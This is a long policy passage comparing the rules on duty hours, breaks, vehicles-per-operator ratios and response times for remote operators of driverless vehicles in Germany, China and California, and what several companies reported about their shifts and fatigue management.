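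Stopping also makes handovers easier. A new air traffic controller has to understand the traffic while it keeps moving, before the old controller leaves. The CAA allows up to 15 minutes for a shift handover without counting it in the incoming controller's duty period. The new operator of three parked robots can study them one at a time. Frequent changes of operator would delay deliveries somewhat but reduce safety very little, which removes one of the main objections to short sessions.

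The risk of stopping a machine depends on where it stops. A robot stopped across a narrow pavement blocks wheelchair users, and a robotaxi stopped in a junction can delay an ambulance, as has happened in San Francisco. Drones can land, but they can't hover until an operator's break is over. A regulator could allow more machines per operator if a company shows that its machines can reach a harmless stopping place by themselves when the remote link is cut. Machines that can't do this need relief staff on hand, as aircraft do.

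A robot's ability to stop is a weaker argument for relaxing limits on duty and rest. A parked robot is safe while it waits for a tired operator, but it moves again when that operator tells it to. In January 2024, a mistaken command sent a Waymo robotaxi through a red light, creating a danger that a delayed response would have avoided. The minimum rest period of 10 to 12 hours that controllers now have in both countries is therefore the aviation rule that remote operators could adopt with the fewest changes.

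## Germany's ordinance on remote driving

Germany's StVFernLV, in force since 1 December 2025, is a binding ordinance for people who drive vehicles on public roads from a control room. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), as it is formally titled, lets each remote operator drive only one vehicle at a time. Operators must observe the "applicable" rules on driving and rest times, which come from road transport rather than aviation, but the ordinance sets no session length, break or maximum shift of its own.

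The ordinance covers cars, vans, trucks and buses. Anyone who steers one remotely is legally its driver while they control it or should be controlling it. An operator who looks away for ten seconds is therefore in the same legal position as a driver who does so behind the wheel.

### A five-year trial

The ordinance expires at the end of November 2030. An earlier draft, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), allowed for one five-year extension. The ministry expected companies to use remote driving for car-sharing, taxis and freight, and for taking over self-driving vehicles that reach the edge of their operating area. Companies can also use individual exemptions under older vehicle-licensing rules until 31 December 2026.

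During the trial, the vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must have independent researchers study how remote driving affects traffic and the operator, and whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. Their final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered, and interim reports are due every year. These studies could supply the evidence on fatigue that regulators lack. But if a company registers a vehicle after November 2027, the final report isn't due until the ordinance has expired, so any decision on what follows may depend on interim reports.

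The ordinance's legal basis is disputed. The ministry relied on a clause that allows temporary exceptions to road traffic law for experiments. According to *Germany*, an analysis by the international law firm Bird & Bird, the Conference of Transport Ministers had declared this clause unsuitable in October 2024. The clause requires the ordinance to prevent risks to road safety, and Bird & Bird questions whether that is possible given transmission delays and the operator's distance from the vehicle.

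### Who may drive, and where

An operator must be at least 21, be employed by the vehicle's keeper, and have held a licence for that class of vehicle for three years without interruption. The operator must also meet the medical standard for drivers who carry passengers and have no more than three penalty points for traffic offences. Both the operator and the workstation must be in Germany.

The keeper must train each operator on workload, transmission delays, motion sickness caused by the screens, and how to take over a vehicle and hand it back. The keeper must also check regularly that the operator still drives safely, for example by reviewing recorded journeys or using a simulator.

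A company needs approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority for the vehicle and from the state authority for the area where it will drive. The state authority examines whether an operator can drive the area's roads remotely. It looks closely at places with weak radio coverage, such as tunnels and streets between tall buildings, and may order test drives in dense traffic. It can also require a safety driver on board for a time, or forbid passengers.

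The area permit requires a "sufficient number" of qualified operators for the vehicle, but the ordinance sets no general minimum. The authority must withdraw the permit if the company no longer has enough operators. It can also add conditions to ensure that the company keeps meeting this requirement, so it could probably set a minimum number of operators for a particular route.

### A workstation that can stop the vehicle

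The workstation must stay in one place during the drive and have hand and foot controls. For cars and vans, the screens must show a horizontal view of at least 210 degrees around the vehicle. The operator also hears the sounds around the vehicle and can't switch them off. The top speed is 80 km/h.

The delay between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen, plus the delay between a command and the vehicle's controls, should total no more than 0.2 seconds. If the total is higher, the operator has to slow down:

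adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay in seconds

A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the operator must slow to 40 km/h, so the car still covers 2.8 metres during the delay. The permitted speed falls as the task gets harder. The ordinance does not adjust session length in a similar way, so an operator's maximum session is the same on a quiet industrial road as in a crowded city centre.

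Before starting work, operators take a breath test for alcohol. During the drive, equipment at the workstation continuously checks that they are present and attentive, to the standard that European law sets for drowsiness warnings in cars. If an operator leaves the seat, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop. If an operator seems inattentive, the system warns them and stops the vehicle if they do not respond.

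This is stronger protection than a warning in an ordinary car, which a tired driver can ignore. But it works only after the operator has visibly stopped paying attention. An operator who slept only four hours can pass the breath test, look at the screen and still react slowly, so the equipment doesn't replace minimum rest.

### One vehicle at a time

In its comments on the draft, *Stellungnahme zum Verordnungsentwurf des BMDV zum teleoperierten Fahren*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asked whether one operator could drive several vehicles in turn and, if so, how long the gap between them had to be. The final text in the Bundesgesetzblatt forbids driving another vehicle "at the same time" and mentions no gap, so driving several in turn seems to be allowed.

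An operator who delivers car-sharing vehicles could drive six cars in an hour, switching immediately to a car in another district after each ten-minute drive. The ratio would stay at 1:1, but the operator would have to understand six new traffic situations. Long freight runs involve fewer switches and more continuous steering. A limit of one vehicle at a time applies equally to both jobs, but a short pause before each new vehicle would help more with car-sharing deliveries.

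The wording also leaves open whether an operator who is driving one vehicle may respond to a request from a second, self-driving vehicle, since responding isn't driving. A company would struggle to justify allowing this, because the operator must stay attentive to the vehicle they are driving.

### Which limits on hours apply

For trucks and large buses, the main rules are in *Verordnung (EG) Nr. 561/2006* (2006), from the European Parliament and Council. According to Heinrich Vogel's driver guide, *Lenk- und Ruhezeiten im Straßenverkehr für Lkw- und Busfahrer*, drivers may drive up to nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, and must take a break after at most four and a half hours of driving. The break normally lasts 45 minutes, and drivers normally get 11 hours of rest a day.

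These rules probably apply to a driver who is not in the vehicle. The European regulation defines a driver as anyone who drives the vehicle, even for a short period, and the German ordinance treats the remote operator as the driver. However, the regulation dates from 2006, before remote driving on public roads was a practical concern, so a court might have to settle the question. A company testing a prototype might rely on an exemption for road tests during technical development, listed by the Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, a state labour inspectorate. That argument would be much weaker for a truck carrying paying customers' freight.

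The larger gap concerns cars, because the European limits apply only to goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and to vehicles with more than nine seats, including the driver's. German rules extend similar limits to some lighter vans, but neither set of limits covers an operator who delivers car-sharing vehicles. The word "applicable" suggests that the ordinance doesn't extend the limits to other vehicles.

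Germany's general Working Time Act fills part of this gap. It protects employees wherever they sit, and the ordinance requires every operator to be an employee. When the ordinance took effect, the act allowed eight hours of work a day, or ten if the average stayed at eight. Employees had to take a break after at most six hours of work and have 11 hours of rest between shifts.

An operator could therefore drive a car remotely for six hours without a break, compared with four and a half for a truck and two for a British air traffic controller at a screen. Nothing about the task justifies giving the car's operator the longest session. The limits differ because of the scope of older laws written for people in vehicles or in ordinary workplaces.

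The truck limit also counts only driving time. An operator who makes 25 ten-minute trips between depots during an eight-hour shift drives for four hours and ten minutes, which is less than the four and a half hours that trigger a driving break. Time spent waiting, taking over trucks and handing them back does not count towards that limit, though the general working-time break still applies. For short trips, limiting total time at the workstation would protect operators better than limiting driving time alone.

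### What the BASt study recommended

In *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, a study for BASt, Maag, Gary and Neukum (2025) recommended a rule on driving time and breaks for remote drivers. They also called for attention monitoring, a complete ban on alcohol and other intoxicants, and a system for recording and evaluating incidents.

Their reasons concern workload as much as tiredness. Flat screens make it harder to judge traffic, and video delays can add to the workload and cause motion sickness. Operators may also have to talk to passengers and colleagues while they drive. Maag and colleagues warn that operators may attach less importance to what they do because a crash can't hurt them.

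The study's evidence is thin. Maag and colleagues interviewed 19 experts, compared the law for other kinds of driving, and discussed the results in a workshop. They found hardly any research on who is suited to remote driving and concluded that it was almost impossible to derive rules from the existing literature. Studies of trains, ships and aircraft helped only a little because their surroundings differ greatly from road traffic. Experts can reasonably judge which skills an operator needs, but interviews can't show whether performance drops after one hour or three. There is therefore a stronger case for having a break rule than for choosing any particular number.

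The study recommends training for handovers instead of a time limit. It says the practical course should include every driving task and procedure in daily work, and operators should sometimes drive a real vehicle to keep up their skills. The ordinance similarly requires training in taking over and returning control, and operators must confirm that they are ready before each takeover. It sets no minimum time for studying the scene first.

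The study came out in September 2025, two months after the government published the ordinance, but much of it matches the final rules, including the minimum age and the three-point limit. The ordinance lacks two safeguards that Maag and colleagues wanted: a final examination by someone who had not trained the operator, and a special licence that would expire after at most five years.

### What happened to industry's objections

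Bitkom won its clearest concession on alcohol tests. The draft required one before every journey, and Bitkom pointed out that many journeys last only a few minutes, so operators would have to take several tests an hour. The ministry's November 2024 draft still required this, but the final ordinance requires a test only before working time begins. The change spares operators repeated interruptions and probably reduces safety only slightly, since they work under supervision.

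Bitkom also asked the government to let companies hire remote drivers through service contracts and to create a separate legal role for the business that runs the control room. The government accepted neither proposal. Bird & Bird notes that private owners therefore can't hire an outside firm to drive their cars remotely. The employment requirement also keeps remote drivers under the Working Time Act, which doesn't cover self-employed contractors.

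Other objections led to smaller changes. Bitkom wanted approval for a whole type of vehicle, arguing that separate approvals would make large fleets impractical. Each vehicle still needs its own approval, but a company can now apply for any number of identical vehicles at once. The 0.2-second limit on delay remains, although Bitkom argued that a safe delay depends on speed and on the system. Bitkom also argued that a permanent display of the delay could overload the operator. The final text keeps the display but allows a graphic of the vehicle's estimated position or path instead of a number.

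Bitkom also warned that adaptive speed control might make operators less attentive, which fits the evidence on people who have too little to do. The final technical requirements don't include adaptive speed control, although they require lane-keeping assistance on motorways.

In one respect the government relaxed the rules more than Bitkom had asked. The draft that Bitkom saw required operators to pass an examination by an independent third party, a requirement Bitkom expressly welcomed. Under the final ordinance, operators only have to take part in the keeper's training, so a company that is short of operators decides for itself when a trainee is ready.

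### From advice to control

Germany has separate rules for self-driving vehicles under its 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving. Each vehicle needs "technical supervision", a person who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or switch off the self-driving function. That person must respond when the vehicle signals a problem but need not watch it continuously. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport explained that these rules could not simply cover remote driving too, because they are written for vehicles whose own system does the driving.

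| | Technical supervision | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The vehicle's software | The operator |
| Attention required | When the vehicle signals | Continuous |
| Vehicles per operator | No fixed number in the 2021 act | One at a time |
| Limits on hours | General working-time law | The same, plus driving-time rules for some vehicles |

If a parked van blocks a self-driving shuttle and a person approves a way round that the shuttle proposes, that person is providing technical supervision and may also be responsible for other vehicles. If the shuttle finds no way round and the person steers it past the van, that person becomes its driver, and all the requirements on licences, attention and equipment apply. The ordinance has no exception for low speeds, so it would also cover the slow driving that Tesla allows its remote assistants.

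The change also affects everyone else in the control room. If ten operators supervise 200 shuttles, the ratio is 1:20. When three of them start driving, seven remain for the other 197 shuttles, and the ratio rises to about 1:28. Each driver complies with the limit of one vehicle, but no German rule limits how many vehicles their colleagues can take on in the meantime.

Bitkom asked for explicit permission to combine self-driving and remote driving in one vehicle, and for rules on switching between them. The final ordinance states only that the existing provisions on automated and autonomous driving remain unaffected. A company that wants to do both probably has to satisfy both sets of rules and decide for itself how to handle the switch between them.

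### Britain's position

Britain appears to have no comparable ordinance in 2026. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving beyond the operator's line of sight without a safety driver on board, unless a company had special permission. It recommended a licensing system in the longer term and, like Germany, opposed remote driving from abroad. Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which deals mainly with self-driving vehicles. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027. Under the act, a vehicle does not travel autonomously if a person controls it, or monitors it in order to intervene immediately in the driving. The act therefore treats continuous monitoring by someone ready to brake like remote driving, but not answering a vehicle's occasional requests.

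## Fixed ratios in law: China's one to three and California's Senate Bill 1246

Germany's limit of one vehicle per operator applies only to people who steer. For people who supervise vehicles that drive themselves, China's transport ministry set a limit of three taxis each in a 2023 trial guideline. In 2026, California's legislature considered the same limit in Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246), relaxed it to five, and then dropped it before the bill became law. From July 2028, companies will instead need enough remote operators to respond "immediately".

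### Three taxis per safety officer in China

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cover buses, coaches, taxis and trucks. Self-driving buses and coaches must have a driver or safety officer on board, and trucks should "in principle" have one too. A fully autonomous taxi may run without one if it stays within a designated area and has the city government's approval. The company may then use remote safety officers, but the ratio of officers to vehicles must be "no less than 1:3", which means at most three taxis per officer.

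Besides answering questions, remote safety officers must know the routes and be able to take control of a vehicle in a critical situation. The guideline doesn't state that they must watch their taxis continuously, but they need to notice an emergency before they can step in, so the job looks like remote monitoring with occasional remote driving. Companies must also retrain officers promptly after changing the driving software, which should make officers less likely to expect a car to behave as it did before the update.

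The guideline does not specify which taxis and officers count toward the ratio. If only taxis on the road and officers at their desks count, a company with 240 taxis on the road needs 80 officers at any moment. If officers rest for 30 minutes after every two hours, the company needs 100 on shift to keep 80 at their desks. The guideline sets no session length, break or maximum shift, and only refers to the general rules for transport workers. It also gives no reason for choosing three.

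### How binding the Chinese number is

The guideline has less legal force than the German ordinance. The ministry's General Office issued it as a trial version. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, had seen no final version online by October 2025. The guideline sets no fine for exceeding the ratio. If a company's operations become seriously dangerous, local authorities can order the company to fix the problem and can act under existing laws, such as the Production Safety Law.

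In practice, the 1:3 ratio probably binds companies mainly because the city government can make it a condition of approval. A company needs this approval before it can take the safety officer out of the car. The guideline also lets local transport authorities adopt stricter requirements. It doesn't mention looser ones, but a city that allowed more taxis per officer would probably be departing from the ministry's guidance rather than breaking a law.

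Chinese authorities should at least know how many officers a company plans to use. Before starting a service, the company must give the local transport, traffic police and emergency authorities a safety plan that covers staffing.

### Why companies can announce higher ratios

Chinese robotaxi companies have announced ratios far above three vehicles per person. They may still be following the guideline, because the two ratios may count different people. Suppose a company has 240 taxis on the road, 80 remote safety officers and 12 assistants who answer the cars' requests. It can advertise 1:20 by counting only the assistants and still comply with 1:3. An investor who used 1:20 to estimate labour costs would overlook 80 of the 92 remote staff.

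The guideline may also not cover some taxis. It defines autonomous vehicles as those the industry authorities have already approved as products, so a taxi running on a test or demonstration permit may have to follow that permit's conditions instead.

The term "fully autonomous" is also unclear. The guideline's categories come from a national standard that, like the American one, distinguishes highly automated vehicles, which drive themselves only under certain conditions, from fully automated ones, which can drive themselves anywhere. Today's robotaxis are highly automated, and the guideline requires such taxis to have a safety officer on board. Read literally, it would not allow any current robotaxi to rely on remote officers, at 1:3 or any other ratio. The ministry probably didn't intend this, since it expects even fully autonomous taxis to stay within designated areas. The unclear wording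 gives cities more room to set their own conditions.

A company's city permit and the duties of the people it counts in its ratio would show which explanation applies, but a ratio in an investor presentation would not. That ratio may describe what the company expects its software to allow one day.

### How California's ratio disappeared

Senator Dave Cortese wrote SB 1246, and the union SEIU California sponsored it. The version of 24 March required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis "at all times", according to the Senate Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), so a company could not have averaged a well-staffed morning with a badly staffed evening. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), each violation would have cost $5,000, and after three violations of the bill's provisions the state could have suspended a company's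 permit or reduced its fleet.

If the rule had applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles, the company would have needed 1,000 operators on duty instead of about 70. The bill covered only California, so the required number would have been lower, but still many times Waymo's current staff.

The ratio and the deadline for sending a technician to a stuck vehicle both became looser as the bill moved through the legislature:

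| Stage in 2026 | Robotaxis per remote operator | Time for a technician to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Version of 24 March | 3 | 10 minutes |
| Senate floor summary, 18 May | 5 | 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time |
| Assembly hearing, 22 June | 5 | A maximum set later by the Department of Motor Vehicles |
| Assembly hearing, 1 July | No limit | Guidelines from the department |
| Law signed on 30 September | No limit | Guidelines from the department by July 2028 |

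The change from three to five followed amendments made on 14 May, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026) then listed the ratio as 1:5, and the Senate passed the bill by 27 votes to 9. In June, staff of the Assembly's transport committee recommended removing the ratio. The Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) shows that by 1 July the bill no longer contained the ratio, although it still defined "autonomous passenger service vehicle", a term that no remaining provision used.

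The Assembly passed the bill by 65 to 11 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 28 to 7 the next day. Dropping the ratio therefore made little difference to the Senate vote. The governor signed the bill on 30 September.

Some summaries still describe the old version. The overview in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), dated 2 October, lists a 1:3 ratio and requirements that remote assistants live in the United States and hold a California driving licence. The text of the law on the same page contains none of these. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the official digest, which doesn't mention a ratio either.

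### The study behind the number five

The Senate Transportation Committee reported that ideal ratios in studies ranged from 1:2 to 1:12 and that researchers did not agree on one. The transportation committees of both houses relied mainly on an experiment by Bogg and Birrell in which people monitored simulated automated vehicles.

People were most aware of the situation and made the best decisions when they supervised five vehicles, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). They could briefly handle up to nine before their performance fell significantly. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistook normal driving for a fault and handed over control unnecessarily. People who supervised two robots in the maze experiment behaved similarly.

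These results are a reason to doubt that 1:3 is the safest ratio for monitoring, in China as well as California, and they may explain why the bill's limit changed to five vehicles per operator. They are much less relevant to Waymo, whose assistants answer requests rather than watch cars. Bogg and Birrell deliberately separated monitoring from intervention, so their study can't show how many vehicles one person can assist.

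The Assembly committee wrote that the study suggested a ratio of 1:5 for remote assistants, but also that it suggested higher ratios were still safe. The study's upper figure of nine vehicles applied to temporary surges in monitoring, so it doesn't show that one person can safely monitor nine vehicles all day, and it provides no evidence about a ratio of 1:40.

### What supporters wanted to fix

Supporters mainly cited emergencies. SEIU pointed to the San Francisco power cut. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, California Professional Firefighters said driverless vehicles had interfered with fire or medical scenes in San Francisco more than 70 times in 2023. They described vehicles that parked on fire hoses and blocked ambulances.

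*Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, describes another case from August 2025. A driverless vehicle became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the vehicle and move it.

More remote operators would probably have helped in the power cut. They might have made no difference near Redwood City, where a vehicle would not move. A nearby technician, or a simple way for the officer to put the vehicle in neutral, would have been more useful there. The incidents make a good case for the bill's duties on technicians and vehicle controls. They also show that companies sometimes have too few remote operators, but not that the right number is one for every three cars.

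By August, supporters had shifted their emphasis. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) explained why California's association of cities supported the bill, and his argument did not rely on a ratio. His main complaint was that companies had no duty to send help to the scene, so local emergency crews might have to clear the vehicles themselves.

### One number for different jobs

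The industry's most specific objection was that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the industry called the jobs fundamentally different because drivers steer and brake while assistants give guidance. The bill defined the two jobs separately but applied the same ratio to both.

This is a fair criticism of the wording. A remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time, so a limit of three is too loose for driving, but it could be far too strict for assistance. A company could also count people who were busy driving, which would leave their colleagues with more cars each, as in the German control room. Separate limits for driving and assistance would have answered this objection while keeping a ratio for each.

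A fixed ratio also doesn't account for how often vehicles need help. Suppose two companies each have 300 robotaxis on the road. Each car needs help once an hour at the first company and ten times an hour at the second, and helping takes an operator one minute each time. Under a 1:5 rule, both companies need 60 operators. The first company's operators are busy 8% of the time and may become bored, while the second's are busy 83% of the time, well above the 70% at which performance dropped in several drone studies. If the second company improved its software, its operators would have less to do, but the rule wouldn't let it employ fewer of them.

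The Assembly committee made a similar point when it recommended removing the ratio. It considered a fixed number based on today's vehicles unreasonable because the technology would improve, and it called the $5,000 penalty overly burdensome for a new industry. The first reason is more convincing, because a legislature can lower a penalty but can't easily revise a ratio each time a company releases new software. The legislature could, however, have told the Department of Motor Vehicles to set ratios by regulation and review them every year, as the bill did with response times for technicians, but the committee didn't recommend this.

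Opponents also argued that the legislature should wait. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* pointed out that the department had just taken public comments on three versions of its rules. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted to see how well a new requirement to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds worked. The committee agreed. Waiting helps only if someone collects the results, but San Francisco's agencies had already complained that the department's rules did not require companies to report how often they met the 30-second standard.

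### The rules of April 2026

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may test and operate driverless vehicles in California. It updated its regulations on 28 April 2026. The Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes new requirements for remote drivers and the first requirements for remote assistants.

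Companies must tell the DMV who their remote assistants are, and train and certify them. Assistants and drivers must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. They need three years' driving experience and no negligent-driving points on their record. A foreign licence is enough, which matters to Waymo because about half of its assistants work in the Philippines. If a company uses remote drivers, it must also explain which driving tasks they may do and when, and how it assigns people to be available.

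Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 law has also required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated telephone line and over a voice link at the vehicle. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation and be able to stop it or have it moved.

The DMV's rules limit hours only for remote drivers of vehicles above 10,000 pounds, who may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour duty period, the same limit that applies to truck drivers on board. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit, although a taxi or ride-hailing driver in California may not drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. The committee mentions no limit on hours for remote assistants.

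### What San Francisco asked for

San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments had asked for much more. In its comments on the draft, SFMTA (2025) objected that the DMV had proposed no ratio of staff to vehicles and no standards for remote driving equipment or delay. The draft did not even limit a remote driver to one vehicle at a time. SFMTA rejected the DMV's comparison of remote drivers with test drivers, because a test driver sits in the car, sees the road directly and looks after only one car.

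The DMV does not seem to have adopted these proposals. The Assembly committee's overview of the final rules describes no ratio and no one-vehicle limit. SFMTA later commented that it had asked for regular data on the 30-second standard, and that neither the amended text nor the DMV's statement of reasons mentioned the request. The DMV did, however, respond to industry comments on what remote staff do. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it rewrote its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers after companies complained that the proposed requirements did not match industry standards.

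An earlier draft came closer to a ratio. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, its rules on remote staff would have required manufacturers to assess a maximum number of vehicles and describe it to the DMV. Such a requirement would let the number vary with the company's software, much as the proposed American drone rule does, and the DMV would likewise need to check the evidence for that number.

The DMV can still influence the ratio indirectly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists new powers to restrict a company's fleet size, area and speed when public safety requires it. If a company repeatedly had too few operators for 800 cars, the DMV could limit it to 400 until it hired more. This is more precise than suspending the whole permit, which was previously the DMV's only formal sanction. But the DMV can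 use these powers only after it notices a problem, and it needs good data to do that.

The new reports on stuck vehicles may not provide this data. They cover only vehicles that stop in a traffic lane and need someone to retrieve or drive them, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes while waiting for an assistant's answer and then drives on by itself would not count. Under this definition, Waymo would have had to report fewer than 64 of its 1,593 recorded stops during the San Francisco power cut.

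### What the new law requires from 2028

From 1 July 2028, SB 1246 adds two requirements to the 30-second rule. Companies must staff and assign remote drivers or assistants so that they can "immediately respond" to any request for support. Companies also need enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once.

The law doesn't define "immediately". If the word is taken literally, no company could comply, because any team of limited size will sometimes be busy when a request arrives. In the earlier queueing example, 17% of requests had to wait even when ten operators shared 800 cars on an ordinary day. The DMV or a court will therefore have to decide how long a delay is acceptable and how often it may occur.

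It is also unclear which requests count. The duty appears among the rules on the emergency telephone line, but it covers "all calls or incidents" for which someone requests support. This could include a car's automated request for help at a traffic light that has lost power. If it doesn't, a company could meet the duty by answering firefighters immediately, even if hundreds of cars were waiting for help.

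Two other parts of the provision could weaken it in a large emergency. The company itself estimates how many sessions it has to support, and its estimate will be low if it leaves out citywide power cuts. The duty to respond also lapses when wider telecommunications failures cut a vehicle's cellular connection. This exception is reasonable because extra staff can't reach a car without a signal. But the San Francisco power cut reportedly disrupted mobile networks too, and in a similar event a company might blame the network for delays caused by understaffing. To prevent this, the DMV would need to check which cars had lost their connection.

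The law is stricter about help on the scene. A company must immediately dispatch a technician when a vehicle obstructs traffic after a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official asks for one. If a problem in the company's shared systems disables many vehicles in one area and may create a traffic hazard, the company must tell local authorities where the vehicles are. Remote drivers, but not remote assistants, must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

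City and county lawyers can sue for up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a technician, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. The March version also included a $5,000 penalty for a slow remote response, but the law does not. Instead, the DMV may not renew a company's permit or approve a larger operating area unless the company certifies that it complies with the remote response requirement. Heavy trucks are exempt even from this certification.

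The final version also requires less information about staffing than earlier versions, which would have made companies keep data on how they assigned and staffed remote assistants and drivers. The law requires quarterly records on technicians' response times and on how companies handled emergencies, obstructions and officials' requests. The DMV will publish summaries for each manufacturer, which should make companies easier to compare. But the listed records don't include the number of remote operators on duty, so the public won't be able to calculate the ratio of vehicles to operators.

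Federal law could override SB 1246. California's Senate Transportation Committee noted that the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace state laws on autonomous vehicles. In April, the committee could not tell whether the act would pass.

### What a ratio and a response time each control

A ratio sets the number of operators for a given number of vehicles regardless of demand, while a response-time standard limits how long someone may wait for help and lets the company decide how many operators to use. In the queueing example, each car needed 30 seconds of help an hour. Ten operators for 800 cars would answer more than 99% of requests within 30 seconds on an ordinary day, so a company could meet a 30-second standard at 1:80. A 1:3 rule would require 267 operators for the same cars, and each would spend about 90 seconds an hour helping them.

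Those 267 people would be busy only a quarter of the time even in the tenfold surge that overwhelmed the team of ten. A strict ratio therefore protects against rare events, but it is expensive because the extra staff must be kept on at all times.

| | Fixed ratio | Response-time standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must provide | A set number of operators per vehicle | An answer within a set time |
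| Effect of better software | None until the law changes | Fewer operators needed |
| Effect of a surge | Same staff, possibly longer waits | More staff or fewer requests needed |
| What an inspector needs | A count of operators and vehicles | Times of every request and answer |
| Work it suits best | Continuous monitoring | Remote assistance and emergency calls |

The standards suit different work because response time is measured from a request. If a passenger collapses in a shuttle and nobody presses a button, the company can have a perfect response record even though the passenger got no help. A limit on shuttles per operator at least gives someone a chance to notice. For an assistant who only answers requests, the number of vehicles matters less than how often requests come in and how long each one takes to answer.

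### Complying on paper

A company could meet a ratio by counting people who can't help the vehicles. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, groups remote assistance and remote driving with customer support and dispatching under "remote operations support". If a law counted all of them, an employee who helps passengers find lost phones would improve the ratio without reducing how long cars wait for help. SB 1246 avoided this by naming remote assistants and remote drivers, but it would still have needed to exclude people on breaks and in training.

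Even a company that truly meets the required ratio may still respond slowly if each operator has a fixed group of cars. Suppose the ratio is 1:3 and one operator's three cars all stop on the same flooded street. If each takes five minutes to free, the third waits ten minutes before the operator gets to it.

A company can meet a response-time standard and still leave a fire engine blocked. Suppose a fire captain calls at 18:00 about a robotaxi that is blocking an engine. A qualified operator answers after 20 seconds but cannot move the car. At 18:05 the captain asks for a technician. The company dispatches one at once, and the technician clears the street at 18:34. The company has met the 30-second standard. It has also avoided the new law's $10,000 penalty, because the car moved 29 minutes after the captain requested the technician. The fire engine has still lost 34 minutes. A limit on the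 time until the vehicle moves would cover this delay, although the company would need an exception for crashes and blocked roads.

Companies could also meet the 30-second standard by reserving their best-staffed desk for emergency officials. This would have spared San Francisco's dispatchers their long waits on hold, but it wouldn't have shortened the queue of cars waiting for remote help.

Pressure to answer quickly can make the answers worse. An operator with three requests waiting may approve a manoeuvre after only a glance at the camera. A fast wrong answer would count as a success in a response-time record, so a regulator would also have to check a sample of answers for errors, especially from the busiest hours.

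Neither standard limits fatigue. A company can keep one operator for every three cars, or answer every call within 30 seconds, with operators in the thirteenth hour of their shift. Fatigue may make their answers slower or less accurate, but a tired operator can still pick up within 30 seconds. Of the rules in China's guideline and California's 2026 package, only the 11-hour driving limit for remote drivers of heavy vehicles directly restricts how long a remote operator may work.

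## What companies do: shifts, breaks and vehicles per operator in 2026

American law sets almost no limits on remote operators' hours, so each company sets its own. The main public source on these choices is Senator Markey's inquiry. On 3 February 2026 he sent seven self-driving companies 14 questions, including how many hours operators work per shift, how the company manages fatigue and what policies it has on vehicles per operator. All seven replied by the end of March.

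Four companies gave the length of their shifts, two gave the length of their breaks, and none gave its ratio of vehicles to operators. The longest reported shifts were 12 hours, at the trucking company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Markey's office relied on the companies' own accounts and on follow-up questions, and did not inspect rosters. The inquiry covered only road vehicles, so it has no figures for operators of delivery, warehouse or humanoid robots.

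| Company | Shift | Breaks | Other fatigue measures | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, lengths not given | Training, time off for fatigue, reporting without retaliation | Not given |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including lunch | 10 minutes per 75 minutes worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Questionnaire and manager's check before each shift | Not given |
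| Motional | Not given | Not given | None described | Not given |
| Nuro | Not given | Not given | Fatigue management programme | Not given |
| Tesla | Typically 8.5 hours, including breaks, for at most five days running | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Weekly reminders, software that detects inattention | Not given |
| Waymo | About 9 hours | Agents may log out when tired, no minimum given | Programme that assesses mental overload | Withheld as confidential |
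| Zoox | Not given | "Regular" breaks and lunch | Supervisors monitor performance in real time | Not given |

### Twelve-hour shifts at Aurora

Aurora's trucks run day and night. Its remote assistants alternate between four days on with three off and three days on with four off, which averages 42 hours a week. Four people can therefore cover one desk around the clock with only two handovers a day, if nobody has to fill in during breaks.

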